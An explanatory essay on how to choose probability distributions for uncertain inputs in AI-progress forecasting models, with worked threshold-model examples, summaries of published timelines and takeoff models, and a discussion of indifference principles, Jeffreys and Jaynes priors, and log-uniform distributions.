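# Choosing probability distributions for uncertain inputs in AI forecasting models

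## What an input distribution does in an AI forecast

Quantitative forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve after that. A forecaster builds a model, a set of formulas that turns assumptions about computing power, research and spending into dates. Few of these quantities are known. For example, nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a system that could do any office job, and serious estimates differ by many factors of ten. The modeler therefore represents each uncertain quantity with an input distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the quantity might take. The model draws values from these distributions, so its output is also a distribution, with perhaps a 10% chance that AI reaches the chosen level by one year and a 50% chance by a later one.

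### The threshold model of arrival

The simplest useful forecast compares two quantities. The first is the compute requirement, the training compute that a stated level of AI would need with the algorithms of a stated year. Modelers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. The second is the effective compute available to a leading developer: physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. The system arrives when effective compute exceeds the requirement. Writing R for the requirement and C(t) for the effective compute of year t,

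P(arrival by year t) = P(R ≤ C(t)),

so the probability of arrival by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies at or below that year's compute.

As an illustration, suppose the compute requirement is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Its median is 1e30 FLOP and its standard deviation is 3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOM), so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 1e27 and 1e33 FLOP. Effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP in year 0 and grows tenfold a year. By year 2 it reaches 1e28 FLOP, which is 2 OOM, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, below the median. A normal distribution has 25% of its probability below that point, so the forecast gives a 25% chance that the requirement is met by year 2.

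| Year | Effective compute (FLOP) | Chance of arrival, standard deviation 3 OOM | Chance of arrival, standard deviation 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e26 | 9% | below 0.01% |
| 2 | 1e28 | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 1e30 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 1e33 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1e36 | 98% | nearly 100% |

Each percentage is the cumulative probability of arrival by that year. The density is the slope of the cumulative curve, here the probability per OOM, and it is highest at the median. With the wider distribution, progress from 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP adds 13 percentage points to the chance of arrival, while progress from 1e35 to 1e36 adds 2.5. The same curve also gives quantiles, which are the values that correspond to given cumulative probabilities. The 0.9 quantile, or 90th percentile, is the value with 90% of the probability below it. In this example it is about 7e33 FLOP, which effective compute passes shortly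 before year 8.

Narrowing the distribution to 1 order of magnitude doesn't change the median date, but it cuts the chance of arrival by year 2 from 25% to 2%. For someone preparing for an early arrival, the width of the distribution matters more than almost anything else in the model.

The growth rate of compute then determines how many years each OOM takes. If compute grows by half an OOM a year instead of a full one, the same requirement distribution gives a median in year 8 and a 90th percentile close to year 16. If growth stopped permanently at 1e33 FLOP, the chance of arrival would stay at 84%. The first row of the table gives a 9% chance that year 0's compute is already enough. If no such system exists, the modeler has to explain that probability or remove it. Removing it and rescaling the rest lowers the chance that the system arrives by year 2 from 25% to about 18%.

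Most models have many uncertain inputs, so there is usually no simple formula for the answer. Modelers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model thousands of times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their distributions, and counts the outcomes. One run might draw a requirement of 1e32 FLOP and a growth rate of 0.8 OOM a year, which gives an arrival in 7.5 years. The next might draw 1e28 FLOP and 1.25 OOM a year, which gives an arrival in 1.6 years. The share of runs with an arrival by year 5 estimates the model's probability of arrival by then. If that probability is 25%, ten thousand runs will usually estimate it to within one percentage point, so sampling error is rarely the main problem, and more runs don't correct the error from a badly chosen input distribution.

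Uncertainty about growth also differs from uncertainty about the requirement because an error in a yearly rate accumulates every year. If the growth rate in the example follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of arrival by year 2 rises only from 25% to 26%, but the chance by year 10 falls from 98% to 92%.

### What the main published models forecast

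Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer might be able to afford the computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her distribution for the computation required is a weighted combination of several hypotheses, most of them based on comparisons with the human brain or with evolution. The research institute Epoch AI summarizes the result as a chance of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052.

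Cotra's model is the threshold model with more careful inputs. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, that the price of computation halves about every two and a half, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends add about 0.4 OOM of effective compute a year until her caps on them begin to take effect. At that rate, an error of one OOM in the compute requirement shifts the forecast by about two and a half years. The model estimates when the required compute becomes affordable, which may differ somewhat from when the AI arrives. Epoch AI notes that Cotra thought the model overestimates the chance of arrival by early dates, because it leaves out bottlenecks such as regulation, and underestimates the chance by late dates, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

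In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy forecast the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His simulation gave a median of 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents that simulation, which uses 10,000 samples of the inputs, next to a variant with a more aggressive requirement distribution.

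Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement, but his median year for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, against 2053 for her model. The ten-year difference came from larger spending on training, AI that speeds up its own development, and the use of large amounts of computation to run the finished systems. His median takeoff is also shorter than the takeoff at his best-guess inputs, which is about 5 years, partly because the inputs constrain one another. The gap between the 20% system and the 100% system cannot exceed the total distance still to go, so a low requirement rules out a large gap. Davidson found that this constraint alone lowered the median gap from 4 OOM to about 3.3 and the median takeoff to about 4 years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened the median takeoff by another year.

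The scenario *AI 2027* relied on a timelines model from *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025). They forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of their two methods, Lifland's median was 2027 in April 2025 and 2029 after a revision in May, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

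That method is also a threshold model, but its threshold is a time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Lifland's distribution for the time horizon required for a superhuman coder is a lognormal with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years, a span of just over 4 OOM. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. With 2,000 working hours to the year and steady doubling, it would reach 1 month in about 3.5 years, 10 years in about 6, and 1,200 years in about 9. The full model adds other effects, including the chance that doublings speed up. Because the time horizon grows exponentially, the 80% interval for the requirement translates into a range of little more than five years for the arrival date.

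The successor is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers the path from full automation of coding to superintelligence in one simulation. The project sets the effective-compute requirement by extrapolating time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which it now considers better evidence than comparison with the brain. At Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031, about five years later than in the old model under comparable assumptions. The AI Futures Project traces about one of those years to revised parameter estimates and another to slower projected growth in compute and staff. The other three come from changes in how the model represents automation and experiments, so revising the input distributions alone would have missed most of the shift.

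In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI already does the work of AI research. They ask whether better software alone, with no additional computing hardware, would then make progress accelerate, and how far it would go. The AI Futures Project describes their main evidence as trends in how efficiently AI systems achieve a given level of performance. The answer depends on r, a parameter for the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The outcome again depends on the share of a distribution on one side of a threshold, but here the threshold is 1, and small differences near it matter a great deal.

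### The families of distributions

A family is a set of distributions that share a formula but differ in their parameters. For example, the lognormals form a family, and a median and a standard deviation specify one of them. The table lists the families a modeler is most likely to need. Inputs with a source in the last column come from published models, and the rest are illustrations.

| Family | Range | Parameters | Typical AI input |
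|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Any number, including negative ones | Mean, standard deviation | Highest attainable score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks: mean 2.0, standard deviation 0.25 (Lifland and Jurkovic) |
| Lognormal | Above zero | Median and standard deviation of the logarithm, or two percentiles | Doubling time of the time horizon: 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months (Lifland and Jurkovic) |
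| Uniform | Between two bounds | Minimum, maximum | Month within a known year in which a data center opens |
| Log-uniform | Between two positive bounds | Minimum, maximum | Amount of experience a model needs to tell whether a change helped: 1 to 1,000 seconds in one of Cotra's hypotheses (Epoch AI) |
| Triangular | Between two bounds | Minimum, most likely value, maximum | Delay between training and release, from a quick expert guess |
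| PERT | Between two bounds | The same three as the triangular, with a smooth curve | Construction time of a chip factory |
| Beta | 0 to 1 | Two shape parameters | Success rate on a set of tasks, after some trials |
| Logit-normal | Strictly between 0 and 1 | Mean and standard deviation of the log-odds | Share of research tasks that AI can automate |
| Metalog | Unbounded, or bounded on one or both sides | Coefficients fitted to stated percentiles | An expert's lopsided percentiles for an arrival date |
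| Power law | Above a positive minimum | Minimum, exponent | Damage from the worst AI incidents |
| Mixture | Wherever any of its parts has probability | A weight for each part, plus the parts' own parameters | Compute requirement under rival hypotheses (Cotra) |

Several of these are normal or uniform distributions on a different scale. A lognormal is a normal distribution over the logarithm, a log-uniform is a uniform over the logarithm, and a logit-normal is a normal over the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Much of the choice between families is therefore a choice of scale.

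A normal distribution fitted on the wrong scale can produce impossible values. Suppose a modeler wants the requirement from the worked example, with a median of 1e30 FLOP and a 90th percentile of 7e33, but fits the normal distribution to FLOP rather than its logarithm. The standard deviation must be about 5.5e33 to reach the 90th percentile. The median is tiny by comparison, so almost half of all draws are negative, and a training run cannot use a negative number of operations. Discarding those draws raises the median to about 3.7e33 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the intended value, and cuts the chance that 1e30 FLOP suffices from 50% to roughly one in 7,000.

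A narrower normal distribution would avoid negative values but could not express the uncertainty. To keep 99% of its draws above zero, its standard deviation can be at most 43% of its mean, which puts its 5th and 95th percentiles no more than a factor of six apart. That range is wide enough for the ceiling of a benchmark, where Lifland and Jurkovic put the mean eight standard deviations above zero, but far too narrow for a quantity that might be a thousand times larger or smaller than the best guess.

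Once the scale is right, the distribution family often matters less than the width. A log-uniform distribution with the same median and the same standard deviation of 3 OOM runs from about 6e24 to 1.6e35 FLOP. It gives a 31% chance of arrival by year 2, compared with 25% for the lognormal. Cutting the lognormal's standard deviation to 1 OOM lowers its figure to 2%. The two families differ more seriously at the edges. By year 10, the log-uniform gives a 100% chance of arrival, while the lognormal gives 98%.

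### The decisions, in order

After writing the formulas, a modeler makes these choices for each uncertain input. The order matters because an early mistake is hard to fix later.

1. On which scale to be uncertain. An expert who is unsure by "a factor of a thousand either way" is thinking in OOM, and the distribution should be symmetric there and not in FLOP.
2. Which family to use, and in particular whether the evidence favours a central value or only a range. This is where modelers argue about the log-uniform.
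3. How to fit the parameters. The raw material may be an expert's percentiles or a historical trend, and a fraction such as the share of tasks automated needs a family that stays between 0 and 1.
4. Whether one distribution is enough. If the experts disagree because they hold different theories, a mixture keeps the theories apart where a single wide curve would blur them.
5. Where to put the bounds, and how much probability to give to "never". In the threshold model this includes the probability below today's compute and the probability above any compute that developers will ever have.
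6. How heavy to make the tail, meaning how slowly the probability of extreme values falls off. A handful of data points will rarely settle this.
7. Whether any of it changes the forecast. The modeler reruns the model with the plausible alternatives and compares the probabilities that matter to the decision at hand, which may not include the median.

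## Deciding on which scale to be uncertain

A modeler who knows only that a quantity lies between two bounds often gives every value in that range the same probability. Laplace reasoned this way when he defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of "equally possible" cases, meaning those about which we are equally uncertain. Keynes later named this rule the principle of indifference. As *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) formulates it, someone who has no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes should believe in each equally.

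Even when there are only a few outcomes, giving each one equal probability produces different answers depending on how we list them. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. If the outcomes are life around the star Sirius and no life, the chance of life is 1/2. Splitting "no life" into planets without life and no planets at all lowers that chance to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius. Kass and Wasserman think this rarely causes trouble in practice, because scientific judgment usually points to a sensible list. A continuous quantity is harder, since its square, its logarithm and its reciprocal all describe the same possibilities.

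### Equal probability needs a scale

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less, knowing nothing else about the factory. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If equal ranges of face area are equally probable, it is 1/4, because a 1 cm edge gives a face of 1 cm² and the maximum is 4 cm². If equal ranges of volume are equally probable, it is 1/8, because a 1 cm edge gives a volume of 1 cm³ and the maximum is 8 cm³.

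A standard formula converts a density from one scale to another. If y is a function of x that always rises or always falls, then

p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|,

where dx/dy is the change in x per unit change in y. The formula keeps the probability of any set of cubes the same whether we describe them by length or by volume. When length is uniform between 0 and 2 cm, its density is 1/2 per cm, and the density of the volume v works out at v^(−2/3)/6. That is about 17 per cm³ for a cube of 0.001 cm³ and 0.04 per cm³ for the largest cube, a ratio of 400. A flat density stays flat only if dx/dy is constant, as it is when we convert centimetres to inches. Squares, logarithms and reciprocals all bend it.

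Joseph Bertrand had published a geometrical version of the problem in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a chord at random. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Three ways of drawing the chord give three answers:

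- Choose the distance from the centre to the chord uniformly between zero and the radius. Half of these distances are short enough, so the chance is 1/2.
- Choose two endpoints uniformly on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one endpoint. The chord is longer than the side if the other endpoint falls on the arc opposite, which is a third of the circumference, so the chance is 1/3.
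- Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. The midpoint must fall in a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4.

The puzzle has the same structure as the cube factory. A chord's distance from the centre, the angle between its endpoints and the area of the concentric circle through its midpoint are three scales for its length. Each answer comes from putting a flat density on one of these scales.

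### Doubling times and doublings per year

This problem arises in AI forecasting whenever an input has more than one natural description. Suppose a modeler believes that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every 4 to 16 months but has no view about where the true doubling time falls in that range. The table shows the result of spreading the probability evenly on each of four scales.

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Range | Chance of doubling in under 8 months | Median doubling time | Efficiency gain over five years at the median |
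|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 to 16 months | 33% | 10 months | 64-fold |
| Logarithm of the doubling time | 4 to 16 months | 50% | 8 months | 180-fold |
| Doublings per year | 0.75 to 3 | 67% | 6.4 months | 660-fold |
| Efficiency multiple per year | 1.7 to 8 | 82% | 5.3 months | 2,700-fold |

The first figure is one-third because the range from 4 to 8 months covers 4 of the 12 months between 4 and 16. On the logarithmic scale, 8 months is the midpoint, since it is twice 4 and half of 16. Doubling times of 4, 8 and 16 months correspond to 3, 1.5 and 0.75 doublings a year, and the range from 1.5 to 3 covers two-thirds of the range from 0.75 to 3. Doublings per year can also be converted to a yearly growth factor, with three doublings a year giving a factor of 8.

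All four modelers would describe their input as "anywhere between 4 and 16 months, with no preference". Yet their median estimates of the efficiency gained in five years differ by a factor of about 40, or 1.6 OOM. In the threshold model of the previous section, where effective compute grows tenfold a year, 1.6 OOM equals more than a year and a half of progress.

A flat density over doublings per year implies a density over doubling time that is proportional to the inverse square of the doubling time, so it is 16 times as high at 4 months as at 16 months. With a flat density over the logarithm of the doubling time, the ratio is 4. A modeler who puts a flat density on doublings per year because a spreadsheet uses growth rates has unknowingly expressed a strong expectation of fast progress.

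### Jeffreys's priors

Several statisticians have looked for a rule for choosing the scale. Most of this work concerns priors, which are distributions that represent someone's beliefs before seeing the data. An input distribution in a forecast is often a prior that little or no later data will update.

Harold Jeffreys proposed that a quantity known only to be positive should have a density proportional to 1/x. His main reason was that the rule gives the same form for any power of the quantity. If the edge length of a cube has a density proportional to 1/x, so do its face area and volume. The same holds for reciprocals, so applying the rule to a doubling time is equivalent to applying it to the number of doublings per year. This density gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. Between two positive bounds, it is the log-uniform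 distribution.

In 1946 Jeffreys published a more general rule, which works for any change of scale, not only powers. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the expected data would distinguish one value of the unknown quantity from its neighbours. The rule therefore needs a statistical model of the data, so it can't be applied when there is no experiment in view, as with the compute needed for a system nobody has built. The density also depends on the experiment. If the data will be counts of random events occurring at a steady rate, the rule makes the density of the rate proportional to 1/√x instead of 1/x. For a rate between 0.75 and 3 events a year, that puts 59% of the probability above 1.5, compared with 50% for 1/x.

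Jeffreys did not apply his own general rule everywhere. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the rule gives a density proportional to 1 over the standard deviation squared. He thought it unacceptable that, when the rule was extended to many unknown means, a statistician with 30 observations and a given estimate of the spread would be no less certain about each of ten means than about a single mean. He therefore treated the means separately from the standard deviation. As Kass and Wasserman document, he also stopped claiming that logic determines one correct prior and came to see the choice as a convention, which scientists could settle by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. A convention would make forecasts easier to compare, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting probabilities are good.

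George Box and George Tiao justified a flat density differently. They looked for a scale on which new data would move the likelihood (the curve showing how well each value explains the data) left or right without changing its shape. On that scale, a flat prior treats all possible data sets alike. If measurement errors are always about 20%, for instance, the scale is roughly logarithmic, because a 20% error has the same size everywhere on a log scale. Kass and Wasserman point out that the exact condition is very restrictive, although it often holds approximately in large samples.

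### Jaynes's transformation groups

In *Prior Probabilities*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1968) tries to derive the scale from the statement of the problem. He starts from the requirement, which is hard to dispute, that two people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. He then asks which changes to a problem would leave a person's information unchanged.

Suppose one forecaster measures a doubling time T in months and another measures it in weeks, and neither has any idea of its size. Write f(T) for the density in months and g for the density in weeks, and let q be the number of weeks in a month. The two forecasters are describing the same thing, so the change-of-variables formula requires f(T) = q × g(qT). If they are equally ignorant, f and g must be the same function, so f(T) = q × f(qT). Jaynes requires this for every possible unit and hence for every positive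 q. Setting T = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, a density proportional to 1/x. (His own example has two observers counting random events with watches that run at different speeds.)

A transformation group is the set of changes that leave a problem equivalent, and different groups single out different scales. If the unknown is a position and we don't know where the origin is, the density must be flat. Jaynes argues that the density 1/x applies to quantities whose unit of scale is arbitrary, not to every positive quantity. He shows this by using a formula to convert an unknown position into a positive number. To be consistent with the flat density on the position, the positive number must have a density other than 1/x.

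The density 1/x has infinite total area, so a Monte Carlo simulation cannot draw from it. The area from 1 to 10 months equals the area from 10 to 100, and there are infinitely many such intervals in both directions. Statisticians call such a density improper. They can often still use one as a prior, because multiplying it by the likelihood of enough data gives an ordinary distribution, but a simulation has to draw from the input distribution directly.

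A log-uniform distribution needs bounds before a model can draw from it, and the answer depends on those bounds. In the cube factory, it needs a smallest edge. If that is 0.5 cm, the chance of an edge of 1 cm or less is 50%, whether the calculation uses edges, areas or volumes. If the smallest edge is 0.1 cm, the chance is 77%, and if it is 0.001 cm, the chance is 91%. Jaynes regarded complete ignorance of scale as an idealization, since changing the scale from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy always changes a practical problem. He held that the argument still works within the range where we are ignorant. For a modeler, that means justifying the bounds before relying on the distribution between them.

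Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, applied the method to Bertrand's chord by imagining someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so he argued that a definite answer must not depend on either. Invariance to size rules out choosing random endpoints, and invariance to position rules out choosing a random midpoint by area. That leaves only choosing the chord's distance from the centre uniformly, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

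The experiment is good evidence about tossed straws, but weaker evidence that "at random" had one meaning all along. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that Jaynes's method can yield all of Bertrand's answers, because the same symmetries take different mathematical forms under different procedures for selecting the chord. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reaches a more permissive result. It takes indifference to require only that rotating the circle make no difference, and a theorem then shows that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle. On either view, someone has to specify how the chord is selected before calculating a probability.

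### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also promoted maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution consistent with what the modeler knows. For a finite list of outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If the modeler knows nothing else, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. If the modeler also knows an average, the method moves the probabilities away from uniform only as far as needed to match it.

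For continuous quantities the method needs the very thing the modeler is looking for. Simply replacing the sum with an integral gives a quantity whose maximum depends on the scale: in the doubling example, maximizing it over months gives 33%, and maximizing it over doublings per year gives 67%. Jaynes corrected the formula to

H = −∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) is a reference density that represents ignorance. The result no longer changes when we rename the quantity. But if all we know is a pair of bounds, the distribution with the highest entropy is m(x) itself, rescaled to sum to one. Jaynes acknowledged this gap and proposed transformation groups to supply m(x), so maximum entropy inherits whatever is wrong with them.

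Maximum entropy can also conflict with conditioning, the usual rule for learning from evidence, as Kass and Wasserman explain, following the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. If we know only that a die's expected score is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the roll was odd, conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But if we add "odd" as a second constraint and keep the expected score at 3.5, maximum entropy gives them about 22%, 32% and 47%. The method is still useful once a modeler has chosen a scale and knows something about the input on that scale. For a given mean and standard deviation and no bounds, it gives a normal distribution on that scale, so the input itself is lognormal if the scale is logarithmic.

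### Norton's and van Fraassen's objections

Norton accepts the principle of indifference and concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance. He argues that someone in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in every claim that might be true or false, and in each of its parts. Those degrees of belief can't be probabilities, because the probabilities of a claim's non-overlapping parts must add up to the probability of the whole claim.

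His strongest example, a puzzle from Richard von Mises, concerns a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water has the same range, so the problem gives no reason to prefer one ratio over the other. A density that is flat on one ratio is not flat on the other. A density proportional to 1/x has the same form on both, but so do infinitely many others.

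The doubling example has the same mathematics. In units of 8 months, the doubling time and the number of doublings per 8 months both range from 1/2 to 2. Giving both quantities the same distribution fixes the chance of a doubling time under 8 months at 50%, but it doesn't determine the rest of the distribution. A log-uniform gives a 16% chance of a doubling time under 5 months, while a triangular distribution on the logarithm, with its peak at 8 months, gives 5%. A modeler who accepts the symmetry therefore still needs another reason to choose a log-uniform.

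Norton then shows that with enough ignorance, no probability density meets the requirements of symmetry. If we know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1, we can redescribe it as 1 − x or as 1 − √(2x − x²). Applying either formula twice returns x, so the relation between x and its replacement is perfectly symmetrical. The formula 1 − x sends values of x below 0.5 to values above 0.5, while the other formula sends them to values above about 0.13. If the density must keep the same form under both redescriptions, these two regions must have equal probability, which leaves none for the values between 0.13 and 0.5. Repeating the argument with cutoffs other than 0.5 shows that no part of the range can have any probability.

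Norton also criticizes the derivation of 1/x, arguing that someone who measures in minutes and someone who measures in seconds both know that the second person's numbers will be 60 times larger. Their positions therefore differ, contrary to Jaynes's claim that they are identical, and at best the difference seems too small to matter. This seems right to me as a criticism of a proof, but a forecaster may not need one.

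A symmetry argument can pick out one answer to a puzzle, but van Fraassen objects that whether the process has that symmetry is a matter of fact, which ignorance cannot establish. There may be reason to spread the probability over length if a machine cuts the cubes to length, but volume makes more sense if it pours measured amounts of metal.

Jaynes replied to such doubts that the principle works. James Clerk Maxwell used a judgment about equally possible cases to predict how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density, and experiments later confirmed his prediction, which had at first seemed to contradict common sense. Jaynes concluded that we should be indifferent between equivalent problems rather than between events. But he conceded that he could not solve the wine and water problem this way, because it leaves so much unspecified that there may be no solution that satisfies all the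 invariances. Physicists could also test Maxwell's assumption within a reasonable time, while someone forecasting the compute requirement for a system that doesn't exist usually can't test theirs.

The better reply to Norton is that forecasters are not completely ignorant. He allows equal probabilities when we know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman rely on the same kind of knowledge when they appeal to scientific judgment. A modeler generally knows something about what makes algorithmic progress fast or slow, and can use that knowledge to choose a scale when a pair of bounds gives no reason to prefer one.

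### Choosing the scale on which causes add

The most useful rule is to express uncertainty on the scale where the causes of variation add together. That scale is the quantity itself when the quantity is a sum of uncertain parts, and its logarithm when the quantity is a product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, has approximately a normal distribution. On the scale where the contributions add, errors of equal size in either direction are about equally likely, and a centre and a standard deviation describe the uncertainty well. On another scale, the same distribution is lopsided. Choosing the scale where contributions add therefore usually leads to a bell curve rather than a flat density, since extreme values require many contributions to err in the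 same direction.

Training compute is a product. For today's language models, it is roughly six operations times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it trains on). If the parameters and tokens needed each have a standard deviation of 1 OOM, and the errors are independent, the compute requirement has a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOM. A data center's completion date, by contrast, depends on the sum of successive permitting, construction and installation times, so it makes sense to express the uncertainty in months.

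The natural scale for algorithmic progress depends on whether its causes add or multiply. If new architectures, better data and better training methods each contribute some number of doublings a year, their contributions add, and the natural scale is doublings per year. If progress depends on the product of the number of researchers, the experiments each can run and the gain per experiment, the natural scale is logarithmic. On the logarithmic scale, a modeler also doesn't have to choose between doubling times and growth rates, because if one is lognormal, so is the other. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time of the time horizon is equivalent to 1.3 to 4.8 doublings a year.

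The choice of scale still matters after an expert has given a median and one other percentile. Suppose the expert's median doubling time for efficiency is 8 months, with a 10% chance that it is below 5 months. The 90th percentile is then 11 months if the distribution is normal over months, and 12.8 months if it is lognormal. If the distribution is normal over doublings per year, the 90th percentile is 20 months, because 5 months is 2.4 doublings a year, which is 0.9 above the median rate of 1.5, and a rate 0.9 below the median is 0.6. Over five years, efficiency grows about 44-fold with a doubling time of 11 months, but only 8-fold with one of 20 months. The easiest check is to ask the expert directly for the 90th percentile.

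The rule has limits. When one cause dominates, the distribution takes that cause's shape, even on the right scale. When causes move together, their uncertainties don't partly cancel. In the example, if larger models need proportionally more data, the standard deviation of the compute requirement rises from 1.4 OOM to 2 OOM. The central limit theorem also describes the middle of a distribution much better than its extremes, so it gives little support to a stated 1-in-1,000 chance.

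A lognormal distribution over doubling time allows very long doubling times but not infinite ones, so it rules out a complete halt in progress. The normal distribution over doublings per year in the last example gives a 1.6% chance that efficiency stops improving or declines. The modeler should decide whether that is a real possibility or just a side effect of the distribution's shape.

Many quantities mix sums and products, and sometimes nobody knows which matter more. In that case, if the quantity is positive and its plausible values differ by large factors, I would start with a distribution over its logarithm, then rerun the model on at least one other scale. If changing the scale moves the chance of an early arrival from 20% to 40%, the forecast should give that range.

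## When a log-uniform spread is a reasonable default

A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude between its bounds the same probability, so the modeler only has to choose a lowest and a highest value. This is useful when people know very little about an input, because the modeler doesn't have to defend a best guess and anyone can check the probabilities by counting orders of magnitude. But the two bounds determine every probability in the distribution, so they need more care than a rough range usually gets.

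### Density, median and mean

If a quantity x lies between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, its log-uniform density is

f(x) = 1 / (x × ln(b/a)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that the quantity is at most x equals ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), which is the share of the OOM between the bounds that lies below x. The median is √(ab), the geometric mean of the bounds, and the mean is (b − a) / ln(b/a).

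Suppose a modeler thinks a system will require between 1e26 and 1e36 FLOP of compute. A log-uniform distribution over that range gives each of the 10 orders of magnitude a 10% probability. The median is 1e31 FLOP, but the mean is 4.3e34 FLOP, which is higher than 86% of the distribution. The top order of magnitude contributes nine-tenths of the mean, so for a range this wide, the mean depends mostly on the upper bound.

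If effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP and grows tenfold a year, as in the threshold model, the cumulative chance of arrival rises by 10 percentage points every year for ten years. A log-uniform compute requirement and steady exponential growth therefore make each of those years equally likely to be the year of arrival.

Moving either bound changes the probability of every OOM:

| Bounds (FLOP) | Probability per OOM | Median | Mean | Chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough |
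|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 to 1e36 | 10% | 1e31 | 4.3e34 | 20% |
| 1e26 to 1e37 | 9.1% | 3.2e31 | 3.9e35 | 18% |
| 1e26 to 1e41 | 6.7% | 3.2e33 | 2.9e39 | 13% |
| 1e25 to 1e36 | 9.1% | 3.2e30 | 3.9e34 | 27% |
| 1e27 to 1e36 | 11.1% | 3.2e31 | 4.8e34 | 11% |

Raising the upper bound from 1e36 to 1e41 FLOP cuts the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough from 20% to 13%, even though the modeler has learned nothing about ways to build the system with little compute. The lower bound affects the chance of early arrival even more. Moving it from 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP cuts the chance that 1e28 FLOP is enough from 27% to 11%.

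### Bounds from published estimates

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) relies heavily on log-uniform inputs. The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilizations, yet we see none. People usually estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

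A toy example shows how multiplying point estimates can mislead. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting them all to 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 1e44. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

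For the real equation they gave six of the seven factors log-uniform distributions:

| Factor | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 | 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 | 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence | 0.001 | 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | 0.01 | 1 |
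| Years for which a civilization is detectable | 100 | 10 billion |

For the seventh factor, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the model uses a lognormal for the rate at which life begins, with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The model's mean is 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but its median is 0.32. It gives a 52% chance that the expected number is below one, and a 38% chance that the number is so low that we are alone in the observable universe.

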